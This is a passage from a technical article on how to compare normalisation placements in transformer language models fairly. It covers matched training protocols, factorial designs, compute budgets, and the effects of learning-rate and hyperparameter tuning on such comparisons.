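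After fine-tuning, the gains look larger. At 250 million parameters, the average over seven tests rose from 36.93 with Pre-LN to 41.34 with Mix-LN. More than half of that gain came from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where the score rose from 38.35 to 56.12. Always answering "no" on BoolQ scores about 38 and always answering "yes" about 62, so the jump may come more from a change in guessing than from better understanding. At 1 billion parameters, Pre-LN was slightly ahead on BoolQ, and Mix-LN led by 1.65 points on average. After further training on human preferences, the 1-billion-parameter Mix-LN model reached a final reward of 1.32, compared with 0.75 for Pre-LN.

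### Can more published models repair the comparison?

One popular way to try to separate the effects of design choices is to fit a regression across many models. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) did this with 92 pretrained models of between 11 million and 110 billion parameters. They recorded each model's architecture and training data, and trained a predictor based on decision trees to estimate scores on 12 benchmarks. Few developers release their full training data, so the researchers also had each model generate thousands of texts, classified the texts by type, and added the results to the documented features.

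Adding these features to model size and token count as predictors reduced the prediction error on every benchmark, by 3% to 28%. Most of the influential features concerned data or scale. Architectural choices unrelated to scale had minor effects, although the type of normalisation mattered in some cases.

A predictor can be accurate without showing which design choice caused a difference, because if two features always occur together, it can use either one and do equally well. Liu and colleagues call their analysis observational and say that causal claims need experiments. They also warn that some designs were popular in particular years.

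After corrections for size, token count and publication bias, models with RMSNorm still scored about 0.023 higher in accuracy than models without it. But Kim and colleagues saw no notable difference when they swapped LayerNorm for RMSNorm in otherwise identical models. The two studies measured different things at different scales, so they don't strictly contradict each other. A likely explanation, though, is that models with RMSNorm tend to be more recent, and recent models tend to have better data. A regression on normalisation placement would have this problem to a greater degree, because output norm and Peri-LN have been common only since 2024. They are also common in few model families, and different sizes of one family, such as Gemma, are not independent tests.

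Liu and colleagues checked two of their findings about data by pretraining 460-million-parameter models on different mixtures. The results mostly agreed with the regression, but Liu and colleagues ran no such check on architecture.

A stricter approach is to search existing models for pairs that happen to match. Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov (2026) tried this in *GENEB* with models of DNA sequences, which vary widely in design. Among 40 models tested on 100 tasks, they found 31 pairs that share two of three properties (architecture, tokenisation and type of training data) and differ in the third. They scored the models with the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

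Six of these pairs compare an encoder, which reads a sequence in both directions as BERT does, with a decoder, which reads it in one direction as Llama does. The encoder did better in all six, but the margins ranged from 0.002 to 0.127. The same encoder had both the smallest and the largest margin, against different decoders, so something other than the encoder–decoder difference must also affect the results. That encoder appears in three of the six pairs. Similarly, all three comparisons between decoders and Mamba use the same Mamba model, so any flaw in that model affects all three.

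Ledneva and colleagues acknowledge that their matched models can still differ in size (within a factor of two where possible), training time, exact data, network shape and training objective. For several groups, such as the models trained on plant genomes, they found no suitable match and drew no conclusion. Matching is even harder for large language models, because no two families in the table above share training data but differ in normalisation placement. Some researchers have therefore retrained the Llama, Qwen and Olmo designs on a common dataset.

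Comparing generations within one family removes some differences, since the same company tends to reuse its code and data sources. Gemma is the natural choice, because Gemma 1 used Pre-LN and Gemma 2 switched to Peri-LN. *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* (2026) used the family to investigate a failure in Gemma 4, detected from the smallest singular value of the residual stream (roughly, how much the stream varies in its least active direction). Peri-LN alone does not explain the failure, because Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 also have Peri-LN and passed the same test, as did Gemma 1.

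Peri-LN is therefore not enough to cause the failure on its own. If every Peri-LN generation had failed, the result would have been much harder to interpret, because any other change between Gemma 1 and Gemma 2 could still have been the cause. Comparisons within a model family are better for ruling out a design choice as a sufficient cause than for showing that it is the cause. Gemma 4 also has new changes that could explain its result, such as a scaling factor that Google DeepMind added to every block to keep activations within range.

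Other model families also change several design choices at once. Qwen 3 added QK norm and dropped the bias terms on queries, keys and values in the same generation. Checkpoints from a single training run avoid this problem, and they can show when a feature such as a massive activation first appears. But they all have the same normalisation placement, so they can't show its effect.

### What published models are good for

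Comparing published models is an easy way to find effects worth testing. The largest channel's share of the variance was 59% in one Pre-LN model, 32% in another and 1.4% in a model with output norm. Data, QK norm and training length might each account for some of this gap, but it is large enough to justify a matched experiment. Aparin and Gaintseva's guess about Gemma is also worth testing, and measuring Gemma 1 would be a quick first check. If Gemma 1's lengths vary as much as Gemma 2's, Peri-LN is probably not the explanation.

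Published models are also useful after a controlled experiment, for checking whether its result appears in models that people use. *Mix-LN* examined published models first, but its evidence makes a stronger case when the controlled experiment comes first. The small matched pair shows that Pre-LN can make deep layers nearly redundant, and Llama 2 7B, a large Pre-LN model trained on far more data, has nearly redundant deep layers too. If Llama 2 had lacked this pattern, the result would still have been true of small models, but there would have been much less reason to care about it.

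## What must be held fixed in a matched comparison, and what cannot be?

A matched pair is two models trained from scratch under the same conditions except for one stated difference. Even then, "the effect of placement" can mean several things, so the design should start with the quantity to be estimated. A simple choice is the average difference in final loss:

$$\Delta(r)=\mathbb{E}_s\big[L_B(r,s)-L_A(r,s)\big]$$

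Here $A$ and $B$ are two placements and $L$ is the loss on held-out text, so a negative $\Delta$ means $B$ did better. The recipe $r$ covers the optimiser, learning rate and schedule, batch size, weight decay, initialisation and number of training tokens. The seed $s$ fixes the random initial weights, the data order or both. The formula omits the dataset, tokeniser, depth, width and context length because they are held fixed, but the result holds only for the values chosen.

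### A protocol

All four placements fit one equation:

$$x_{l+1}=N_3\Big(x_l+N_2\big(F_l(N_1(x_l))\big)\Big)$$

Each $N$ is either RMSNorm or the identity function. Pre-LN uses RMSNorm only for $N_1$, output norm only for $N_2$, Peri-LN for both $N_1$ and $N_2$, and Post-LN only for $N_3$.

1. Implement the equation once, with three switches, so that both models share the attention code, the optimiser and the data loader.
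2. Test the code at the real width. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, found that a fast GPU version of RMSNorm let each position use information from the next token, but only at one particular width. The loss was very low because the model could partly see the answer, and tests at smaller widths had missed the leak. The test that exposed it changes a later token and checks that no earlier output moves.
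3. Give both models the same tokenised text in the same batches and the same order. Sengupta confirmed this by comparing a hash (a short fingerprint) of the first batch. Hashing a few later batches as well would catch a data loader that drifts after a restart.
4. Copy the initial weights from one model to the other, and check that they are equal.
5. Fix the depth, width, number of heads, context length, tokeniser, numerical precision and token budget.
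6. Choose the outcome measures before training. The main one should be the loss on a fixed held-out set that played no part in tuning. Sengupta used the same validation text for tuning and for the final comparison, and accordingly calls the results development results.
7. Log the gradient norm at every step, and write down in advance what counts as a spike and what counts as a divergence.
8. Report every run, including the failures.

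Step 4 is necessary even if both runs use the same seed. In *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) removed some position-related terms from attention to see whether this changed the benefit of one kind of training data over another. Both models used the same seed, but building the smaller one drew random numbers in a different order, so 53 of the 140 tensors they shared started with different values. The estimated interaction between architecture and data was −0.69. After the researchers copied the shared weights explicitly, it was +0.07, with an interval that included zero.

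Initialising RMSNorm gains to 1 uses no random numbers, so moving a norm should leave the random number sequence unchanged, and one line of code can check this.

Two models can't always start from exactly the same weights. Bertsch and colleagues varied choices that add parameters or change the shapes of matrices, so they reused the same initial weights where they could and drew new ones only for the new parts. In their table of 26 models, two with the same architecture but different initial weights scored 35.2 and 38.8 on HELMET, a set of long-context tasks. That gap is nearly as large as the 3.8-point drop they measured after adding output norm and QK norm to the Llama 3 design. In another pair with the same initial weights, the model pretrained with 8-bit arithmetic in its linear layers scored 42.7, compared with 38.8 for the other. This difference could come from precision or just run-to-run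 variation, and holding precision fixed removes the need to determine which.

Kim and colleagues trained Post-LN, Pre-LN and Peri-LN models at three sizes with five seeds each and, as they state, left diverged runs out of their benchmark averages. Their per-seed tables show which runs are missing. Five of the 15 Pre-LN runs diverged, two at 400 million parameters and three at 3.2 billion, compared with one of 15 for Post-LN and none for Peri-LN. The Pre-LN average at 3.2 billion parameters is therefore based on two runs. For someone paying for a single large run, Pre-LN's one-in-three failure rate probably matters more than the 1.9-point gap between the Pre-LN and Peri-LN averages at 3.2 billion.

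Researchers should report the failure rate separately from the loss of the runs that finished. Averaging a diverged run into the loss gives a meaningless number, and replacing it with a run from a seed that didn't diverge hides the most practical difference between the designs. The failure rate also depends on the training recipe. Kim and colleagues trained Pre-LN and Peri-LN at the same learning rate but Post-LN at a much lower one, so Post-LN's single failure doesn't show that it is more stable.

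### What changes when only the placement changes

Moving a norm doesn't change the shape of any weight matrix, so two models that differ only in norm placement can start from the same random weights, although they still compute different functions at initialisation.

The last column of the table shows what a stream of (3, 4) becomes after a toy sublayer that multiplies its input by 0.1. The other columns give the number of gains in a 12-layer model of width 768. These counts include the final norm where the design needs one, but not QK norm or any norm on the embeddings.

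| Placement | Gain vectors | Gain parameters | Stream after the toy sublayer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-LN | 24 | 18,432 | (0.85, 1.13) |
| Pre-LN | 25 | 19,200 | (3.08, 4.11) |
| Output norm | 25 | 19,200 | (3.85, 5.13) |
| Peri-LN | 49 | 37,632 | (3.85, 5.13) |

Output norm and Peri-LN give the same result here only because the toy sublayer is linear. A real sublayer contains a softmax or an activation function, so the two would differ.

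The same thing happens at realistic sizes. Suppose every weight starts with a standard deviation of 0.02, a common choice. An ungated ReLU feed-forward sublayer with 3,072 hidden units then turns a normalised input into an output with a typical size of about 0.43. GPT-2's initialisation also divides the last matrix of each sublayer by the square root of the number of sublayers, which reduces the output to about 0.09 in a 12-layer model. Pre-LN adds this small output directly to the residual stream. Output norm and Peri-LN first scale it back up to 1, so the same initialisation rule no longer reduces what the sublayer adds to the stream.

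Some researchers choose the initialisation separately for each design. *KiteNorm* (2026) gives its Mix-LN baseline, which combines Post-LN and Pre-LN, a partial version of GPT-2's initialisation because that did best in a preliminary comparison. This is reasonable, but any difference in results may then come from initialisation as well as placement.

Weight decay also has a different effect in each design, even when it is set to 0.1 in both models. Doubling the last matrix of a Pre-LN sublayer doubles what the sublayer adds to the stream, so a penalty on large weights limits that contribution. Under output norm or Peri-LN, the norm removes the doubling, so shrinking the matrix doesn't shrink the contribution. But a step of the same size changes the direction of a small matrix more than that of a large one, so weight decay there acts more like a control on the learning rate.

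The final norm, which only Post-LN can do without, is a smaller complication. In *Rethinking Normalization Placement for LLMs*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a norm to the embeddings of their Post-LN model, so both of their models have two norms per layer plus one more. The parameter counts are equal, but the extra norm is at the start of the Post-LN model and at the end of the other.

Peri-LN adds norms as well as moving them. It has two more gain vectors than Pre-LN in each of the 12 layers, which adds 18,432 parameters, or about 0.015% of a 124-million-parameter model. One hidden unit per layer in an ungated feed-forward sublayer has the same number of parameters, with 768 incoming and 768 outgoing weights in each layer. Removing one of the 3,072 units from each layer would therefore equalise the counts, though it is very unlikely to change anything.

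Kim and colleagues tested whether Peri-LN's advantage over Pre-LN comes from its extra parameters. They froze the gains of Peri-LN's output norms at 1, so that these norms added no trainable parameters. The model still had a lower loss and fewer gradient spikes than Pre-LN, and learnable gains improved it only slightly more, so the benefit comes mostly from the normalisation rather than the extra parameters.

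That experiment also left out the full recipe's embedding norm, which is a second difference from ordinary Pre-LN. In a separate test, the embedding norm lowered the loss a little, with more effect in smaller models. A small-scale comparison that includes it in only one model could therefore overstate the effect of the norms around the sublayers. Both models can leave it out or both can include it, though a Pre-LN model that includes it is not quite the Llama design.

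### One shared recipe, or the best recipe for each

Since the same setting can act differently on two designs, the shared-recipe effect $\Delta(r)$ may not show which design is better after tuning. That is a separate quantity:

$$\Delta_{\text{best}}=\min_r \mathbb{E}_s[L_B(r,s)]-\min_r \mathbb{E}_s[L_A(r,s)]$$

The invented losses below show how far the two can disagree.

| Learning rate | Pre-LN loss | Peri-LN loss | Difference |
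|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.30 | 3.33 | +0.03 |
| Middle | 3.25 | 3.26 | +0.01 |
| High | 3.40 | 3.22 | −0.18 |
| Best for each | 3.25 | 3.22 | −0.03 |

Each of the four differences correctly answers some question. Someone with a working training script who wants to know what happens after moving a norm needs the row for the script's learning rate. Someone choosing a design for a new model, with time to tune it, needs the last row. Quoting −0.18 as "the effect of Peri-LN" would be misleading, since most of it comes from running Pre-LN at a bad learning rate. Researchers have to decide which difference they want to measure before they search for the best learning rates.

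The clearest discussion of a shared recipe is in *open-sci-ref-0.02* (Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues, 2026), a project that compares datasets. The team trained Llama-like models with QK norm at four sizes, from 0.13 to 1.7 billion parameters, on nine main datasets, using one tokeniser and one family of architectures. In the main comparison, every model trains on 300 billion tokens, and three of the 1.7-billion-parameter runs continue to a trillion. The team released the intermediate checkpoints, logs and code so that other researchers can compare their own runs with the existing ones.

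Nezhurina and colleagues tuned the recipe on two datasets, C4 and FineWeb-Edu, with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, then applied it to the other datasets without retuning. They point out that "holding a component fixed does not make it neutral". The shared tokeniser may suit some kinds of text better than others, and the shared recipe may favour the two datasets used to tune it. They accept this because tuning separately for each dataset would mix differences between datasets with differences in how thoroughly the recipe was tuned. Their results therefore measure the effect of swapping datasets under this protocol, not the best performance possible with each dataset.

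They compared their 1.7-billion-parameter models with models of the same size from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, trained on the same two datasets. Replacing C4 with FineWeb-Edu raised the average score on 11 tasks by 0.035 in the Hugging Face models, almost twice the 0.019 gain in their own. These are single runs, so some of the gap may be chance.

The argument also applies to placement. A recipe that a lab developed over years with Pre-LN models probably favours Pre-LN over a new placement. The bias can also run against Pre-LN. Bertsch and colleagues trained all 26 of their models with the learning rate and schedule of Olmo 3, an output-norm model, and the Llama 3 design, which is Pre-LN, was still among the best at long contexts. The recipe presumably favoured the Olmo design, if it favoured any, which makes the Llama result somewhat stronger.

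### When the effect depends on what was fixed

A matched pair measures the effect of normalisation placement at one combination of the other settings. The effect may change with those settings, which statisticians call an interaction, but one pair can't show this, however many seeds it has.

A factorial design can. In its simplest form, it takes two choices with two options each and trains all four combinations. Ren and colleagues did this with placement and with the way a model reaches its full depth. They trained nine-layer models either with all the layers present from the start, or in three stages that each added three layers. The final losses were:

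| Placement | All layers from the start | Layers added in stages |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN | 2.7603 | 2.7658 |
| Post-LN | 2.7607 | 2.7330 |

A researcher who trained only the first column would conclude that placement makes no difference to loss. One who trained only the second would conclude that Post-LN is better by 0.033. Subtracting the difference in the first column from the difference in the second gives the interaction:

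$$I=(2.7330-2.7658)-(2.7607-2.7603)=-0.0332$$

Ren and colleagues suggest that a newly added block learns more easily when the blocks below it output a normalised stream. Their experiment is quite different from ordinary pretraining, because the small models copied their embeddings and output matrix from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 and were also trained on its predictions. All the main runs used one seed. The 0.0004 gap could easily be chance, and the design provides no direct estimate of how unlikely a gap of 0.033 would be by chance.

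A background choice, in this case normalisation placement, can also change the sign of an effect. *Gradient Boosting within a Single Attention Layer* (2026) tests an attention layer that adds a learned correction to its own output. The correction improved perplexity by 6.0% in a Pre-LN model. In a Post-LN model with the same settings, also with one seed, it worsened perplexity by 9.6%, from 77.2 to 84.6. A study that used only Post-LN would have rejected the correction.

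Depth can matter in the same way. *KiteNorm* includes LayerNorm-Scaling, a version of Pre-LN that shrinks the output of the norms in deeper layers. LayerNorm-Scaling slightly beat ordinary Pre-LN in a 48-layer model but fell behind it in a deeper one.

Interactions also make it unsafe to combine results from separate papers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured how much compute various improvements save in a small model. Multiplying the individual savings predicted a 21.7-fold gain over an older kind of network, but the improvements together gave a 7.9-fold gain.

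A factorial design needs fewer runs than it seems to, because every run counts towards both comparisons. With three seeds in each of four cells, the average effects of placement and of the other choice each come from comparing six runs with six. But the number of cells doubles with each additional two-option choice, so five choices need 32 cells.

Sengupta dealt with this by training half of the 32 combinations of five switches, twice each. The models had about 51 million active parameters and trained on 300 million tokens. One switch changed a Pre-LN model with QK norm into a Peri-LN model with an embedding norm. The others were an attention gate, the Muon optimiser, a hybrid that replaced most attention layers, and mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token to a few of many small feed-forward networks. Sengupta tuned the learning rate for each optimiser but not for each architecture,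 so the effects were measured under a shared recipe.

The extra norms lowered the loss by 0.019, averaged over the other switches. But the benefit was about 0.031 in models with experts and only 0.008 in models without them. Someone testing Peri-LN in a dense model of this size might well have missed an effect that small.

Running only half of the combinations makes some effects impossible to separate, a problem statisticians call aliasing. Sengupta used the 16 combinations in which an odd number of switches is on. Within this set, the pattern that measures the interaction of norms with experts is identical to the pattern for the three-way interaction of the gate, Muon and the hybrid. The 0.031 and 0.008 are therefore right only if that three-way interaction is negligible. It usually would be, but repeating the same 16 combinations with more seeds could not confirm this. That would require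 running some of the missing 16. Aliasing is a milder problem than the collinearity among published models, because the experimenter knows exactly which effects are mixed.

For a first study of placement, QK norm is probably the most useful second factor to vary, since it changes what an input norm is still needed for. Training all four combinations of input or output norm, with and without QK norm, avoids aliasing between the two factors, although the model with output norm and no QK norm may fail to train.

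### What a small study costs

The compute needed to train a transformer is roughly

$$C\approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass costs about twice as much, which brings the total to six operations. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, leave the input embeddings out of $N$, because looking up a vector takes no arithmetic, but include the output matrix and an allowance for attention.

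One of the sizes at which they compare Pre-LN with Post-LN is 134 million parameters. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, such a model trains on about 2.7 billion tokens:

$$6\times(1.34\times10^{8})\times(2.7\times10^{9})\approx2.2\times10^{18}$$

Training two placements with three seeds each takes six runs, or about $1.3\times10^{19}$ operations in total. Whether three seeds are enough depends on how large a difference the study is meant to detect.

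Nvidia's A100, a common data-centre GPU, has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second. At 40% utilisation, one run takes 4.8 hours and all six take 29 hours. This estimate is a little optimistic for a model this small. Nezhurina and colleagues measured 87,710 tokens per second on each A100 with their 0.13-billion-parameter model, and at that speed one run of 2.7 billion tokens takes 8.6 hours.

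Much of the gap comes from attention. When $N$ counts only ordinary parameters, $6N$ leaves out the operations needed to compare every query with every key. Nezhurina and colleagues add $12\,L\,s\,h$ operations per token for these comparisons, where $L$ is the number of layers, $s$ the context length and $h$ the width. In their smallest model, with 22 layers, a width of 512 and a context of 4,096 tokens, this adds about 70% to $6N$. In a 12-layer model with a width of 768 and a context of 1,024 tokens, it would add about 14%, so shortening the context is an easy way to reduce compute if long texts aren't part of the question.

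| Study at 134 million parameters | Runs | Operations | A100 hours at 40% utilisation | A100 hours at the measured speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two placements, three seeds | 6 | $1.3\times10^{19}$ | 29 | 51 |
| The same, with and without QK norm | 12 | $2.6\times10^{19}$ | 58 | 103 |
| Five learning rates for each of two placements, one seed | 10 | $2.2\times10^{19}$ | 48 | 86 |

A university group or a patient individual with one GPU could run all three studies. Compute rises steeply with model size, because a larger model also needs more tokens. Lourie and colleagues calculate that a single run at 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million. At 1 billion parameters, the six-run study, with the same two placements and three seeds, would take about 1,900 A100 hours at 40% utilisation.

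## Should both models share one learning rate, or should each get its best?

Testing five learning rates for each of two placements takes ten runs, while using one rate for both takes two. But a shared rate may suit one placement better than the other. Tuning each placement separately avoids this problem but adds a new difference between the models in how thoroughly each was tuned.

With the invented losses below, the better placement depends on which rule the researcher follows.

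| Learning rate | Pre-LN loss | Post-LN loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 3.31 | 3.27 |
| 0.001 | 3.26 | 3.29 |
| 0.002 | 3.24 | diverged |

Post-LN's loss is 0.04 lower than Pre-LN's when both models use a learning rate of 0.0005, but 0.03 higher when each uses the best of its three rates. A researcher who suspects that Post-LN needs more careful tuning might then spend twenty more runs adjusting its warm-up and weight decay. If that reduced its loss to 3.22, Post-LN would be ahead again by 0.02, but Pre-LN would not have had the same extra tuning.

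### Reversals in real runs

In *SiameseNorm*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens at three learning rates. HybridNorm, one of the designs they tested, mixes Pre-LN and Post-LN. The numbers are perplexities on the training text.

| Design | Rate 0.0004 | Rate 0.001 | Rate 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-LN | 12.61 | diverged | not reported |
| Pre-LN | 11.21 | 10.84 | 10.89 |
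| Peri-LN | 11.25 | 10.84 | 10.89 |
| HybridNorm | 10.91 | diverged | diverged |

At a learning rate of 0.0004, HybridNorm beats Pre-LN by 0.30, but when each design uses its best of the three rates, Pre-LN beats HybridNorm by 0.07. The second comparison isn't conclusive either, because HybridNorm's best rate may lie in the wide gap between 0.0004 and 0.001. Shrinking the sublayer outputs in deeper layers let HybridNorm train at 0.001 and reach 10.65, which is better than Pre-LN at any of these rates.

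Pre-LN and Peri-LN never differ by more than 0.04, so for that pair it hardly matters here whether the models share a learning rate or each get their best. The choice matters most when only one of the two designs tolerates high learning rates.

In the 48-layer models of *KiteNorm*, the best learning rate was 0.005 for Pre-LN, 0.001 for Peri-LN and 0.0005 for Post-LN, so no single rate is close to the best for all three. The paper also gives a full sweep at 1.3 billion parameters for Pre-LN and KiteNorm, a modified Post-LN. Pre-LN's perplexity is 1.34 lower than KiteNorm's at a rate of 0.0002, but 1.07 higher at 0.001. When each model uses its own best rate, KiteNorm's perplexity is 0.54 lower. Comparing the two only at 0.001 would therefore make KiteNorm's advantage look about twice as large.

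### Tuning small models by random search

Settings other than the learning rate might also suit one placement better than another. Lourie and colleagues searched over seven settings: the learning rate, the batch size, two averaging constants in the optimiser, the length of warm-up, the weight decay and a constant in the position encoding. They used random search, which repeatedly draws a random value for each setting from a chosen range and trains a model with those values. They drew the learning rate from between 0.00001 and 0.1 on a logarithmic scale, so values between 0.0001 and 0.001 were as likely as values between 0.001 and 0.01.

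The models were Llama-style, with 4 million to 268 million parameters, and trained on FineWeb-Edu. Lourie and colleagues wanted to know whether the smallest ones could predict the loss of the larger ones through a scaling law:

$$L(p,d)=e+\frac{a}{p^{\,i}}+\frac{b}{d^{\,k}}$$

Here $p$ is the number of parameters, $d$ is the number of training tokens, and $a$, $b$, $i$ and $k$ are constants fitted to the results. The irreducible loss $e$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The law describes the best loss attainable at each size, so a badly tuned model lies above the curve and distorts the fit. They measured loss in bits per character, which allows for differences between tokenisers.

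They fitted the law to models of up to 34 million parameters and tested it on larger ones. With 4 or 16 configurations per size, they saw no reliable law. With 64, the law was clear but its predictions were imprecise, and with 256, its predictions were accurate. Other choices mattered less. Six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable laws. Decaying the learning rate at the end of training cut the squared prediction error on the largest models by 98%, but a rough law was visible without the decay.

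The reason small models need so much searching is that good configurations are rare. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best attainable loss. At 134 million, 28.1% did. If a fraction $q$ of configurations is good, the probability that $n$ random draws all miss is

$$(1-q)^n$$

At 4 million parameters, this is 72% for 4 draws, 27% for 16 and 0.5% for 64. At 134 million parameters, 16 draws are enough to reach 0.5%.

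Even "good" is a loose standard here. A token is typically four or five characters, so 0.1 bits per character is roughly 0.3 nats per token, around ten times the placement effects that Sengupta and Ren and colleagues measured. A search that only reaches this region is therefore too imprecise for comparing two placements.

Getting closer depends on how many settings really matter. Earlier work by Lourie, *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (2025), found that near the best configuration the loss is approximately quadratic in the settings, plus random noise. Only a few directions in the space of settings have much effect, and their number, $\gamma$, acts as the effective number of hyperparameters. If the noise is negligible, the expected gap between the best of $M$ runs and the true optimum shrinks in proportion to

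$$M^{-2/\gamma}$$

Quadrupling the number of runs cuts the gap to a quarter when $\gamma$ is 2, and to a sixteenth when it is 1. In a worked example by Lourie and colleagues, reaching the same quality takes about 14 runs with one effective hyperparameter, 100 with two and about 858 with three. Their estimates of $\gamma$ fell towards 1 as the models grew. They therefore recommend searching thoroughly at small sizes, where runs need less compute, and making only small adjustments at large ones.

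Trying four or five arbitrary configurations per placement does not make a tuned comparison, but not every small study needs 256. The search ranges were extremely wide, and someone who starts from a sensible recipe has already excluded most of the bad configurations.

### Pre-LN against Post-LN

Lourie and colleagues then used this approach to compare placements. They trained 128 Pre-LN configurations at each of 4 million, 34 million and 134 million parameters. They reran those configurations with Post-LN and added more at the two smaller sizes because Post-LN was harder to tune. The Post-LN totals were 511 configurations at 4 million, 512 at 34 million and 128 at 134 million. By their estimates of relative compute, the whole comparison was equivalent to 4.6 runs at 1 billion parameters.

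The search also varied the numbers of layers and attention heads, so the best Pre-LN model and the best Post-LN model may have different shapes. This goes further than the usual per-design tuning, and it would hide a weakness that Post-LN has only in deep networks, because the search could select a shallower one.

Before comparing the losses, they ran four diagnostics:

1. They checked whether the search had come close to the optimum. If it had, the best scores should follow the distribution that the quadratic theory predicts. Both placements passed, but the pattern covered less of the Post-LN scores. At the end of training at 134 million parameters, Lourie and colleagues fitted it to the best 50% of Pre-LN configurations and only the best 10% of Post-LN ones.
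2. They checked whether tuning became easier with size. The Pre-LN scores increasingly bunched up near the best loss. The Post-LN scores moved only slightly in that direction and kept a second peak at a worse loss.
3. They checked whether equal loss still meant equal ability. Both placements fell on the same curve on several tasks, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues had found for other changes of architecture on fixed data.
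4. They fitted a scaling law to the two smaller sizes and used it to predict the third. The prediction was excellent for Pre-LN and reasonable for Post-LN, whose law would probably improve with more tuning.

Pre-LN scaled better than Post-LN over the range tested. Unequal effort is unlikely to explain this, because Post-LN got the extra runs at the smaller sizes.

The comparison is much less clear at larger sizes. When Lourie and colleagues gave each placement its own irreducible loss, Post-LN appeared to overtake Pre-LN beyond the tested range, but Pre-LN stayed ahead when both placements shared one.

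As $p$ and $d$ grow, the two fractions in the scaling law shrink towards zero, leaving only $e$. Comparing very large models therefore means comparing two estimates of $e$, and small models provide little information about it. If parameters and data grow in the best proportion, the law simplifies to $L=e+A\,C^{-s}$, where $C$ is compute as a multiple of the smallest run. The table illustrates the problem with two invented laws of this form, $0.70+0.50\,C^{-0.12}$ and $0.60+0.60\,C^{-0.0918}$.

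| Parameters | Loss if $e$ is 0.70 | Loss if $e$ is 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 1.200 | 1.200 |
| 34 million | 1.004 | 1.010 |
| 134 million | 0.918 | 0.918 |
| 1 billion | 0.832 | 0.817 |
| 70 billion | 0.748 | 0.701 |

The two laws differ by at most 0.006 at the three sizes in the placement study, but by 0.047 at 70 billion parameters. The smaller gap is about as large as the error in a very good fit. The most accurate law that Lourie and colleagues obtained, from a much larger search with Pre-LN, missed the loss at 134 million parameters by about 0.005. When they fitted laws to several independent samples of runs, the curves agreed near the data but spread apart farther away, because their estimates of $e$ varied so much.

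Making the placements share one $e$ only replaces an unreliable estimate with an assumption. The assumption is plausible if $e$ reflects the unpredictability of the text, which no architecture can remove. But a fitted $e$ also absorbs tuning errors and any mismatch between the formula and the real curve. If the Post-LN models are worse tuned at 4 million parameters than at 134 million, Post-LN will seem to improve faster with size than it really does, and if the reverse is true, it will seem to improve more slowly. Post-LN had four times as many configurations at the smaller sizes but was also harder to tune there, so the direction of the error isn't obvious.

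### Harder to tune, or worse when tuned

One placement can reach a low loss with only a few configurations, while another reaches a mediocre loss with almost any. Lourie and colleagues have strong evidence that Post-LN is harder to tune. They also have good evidence that it is worse once tuned in models with 4 million to 134 million parameters, but their evidence for larger models is weak.

They partly merge the two, arguing that an architecture that is better in theory is worse in practice if nobody can find the right settings for it. That's right for a team that can afford only ten runs, but less convincing for a company that will spend months on one large model and could pay for thousands of small runs first.

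*KiteNorm* has more direct evidence about tuned Post-LN. With 48 layers and each design at its own best learning rate, the best of three seeds had a perplexity of 24.81 for Post-LN and 20.24 for Pre-LN. Even the worst Pre-LN seed, at 20.34, was far better than the best Post-LN seed. So tuning the learning rate does not make plain Post-LN competitive with Pre-LN at this depth, though a different warm-up or initialisation might help.

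KiteNorm, which also normalises after the addition, reached 19.08, so a deep model can normalise there and still reach a low loss. But its lead over Pre-LN isn't an effect of placement alone. KiteNorm also adds a norm on each sublayer's input, divides the sublayer's output by twice the number of layers, and penalises the model when the variance entering the outer norm exceeds 1. Its designers also chose the training configuration by experiment.

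### The lesson from optimisers

Researchers who compare optimisers have faced the same problem for longer, and unequal tuning has misled them repeatedly. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared AdamW, the standard optimiser for language models, with ten alternatives. They used Llama-style models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Their main measure was the speedup:

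$$\text{speedup}=\frac{D_{\text{AdamW}}}{D_{\text{new}}}$$

The ratio is the number of tokens AdamW needs to reach a given loss divided by the number the new optimiser needs.

Earlier papers had claimed that new optimisers trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Many of them ran AdamW with a learning rate taken from the GPT-3 recipe, and Wen and colleagues found that tuning that learning rate could make AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. An optimiser with no real advantage could therefore have looked twice as fast if its inventors tuned it but not AdamW. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast, and the speedup from the best ones fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters.

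Their tuning procedure would also work for comparing placements. They changed one setting at a time, kept the change if it lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003, and cycled through the settings until no change helped. In one AdamW example, a longer warm-up and a smaller batch reduced the loss from 3.298 to 3.263. That reduction of 0.035 is slightly larger than the biggest difference between placements in the experiment by Ren and colleagues. Leaving one model's warm-up and batch size untuned could therefore create or cancel a difference of that size.

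Giving both optimisers identical settings wasn't fair either. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW, although the two optimisers are conceptually similar. Stopping early could also mislead, because the loss curves of different optimisers sometimes crossed while the learning rate was decaying. The optimiser with the lower loss halfway through could therefore finish with the higher loss.

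Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, dispute that the speedup shrinks with size. They tuned each optimiser at 190 million parameters and used a theoretical rule to adjust its learning rate and weight decay for wider models. Three of the newer optimisers then kept a speedup of about 1.4 times in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. When they held the learning rate and weight decay constant, the speedup quickly disappeared. The two studies also used different batch sizes, so tuning may not explain the whole disagreement.

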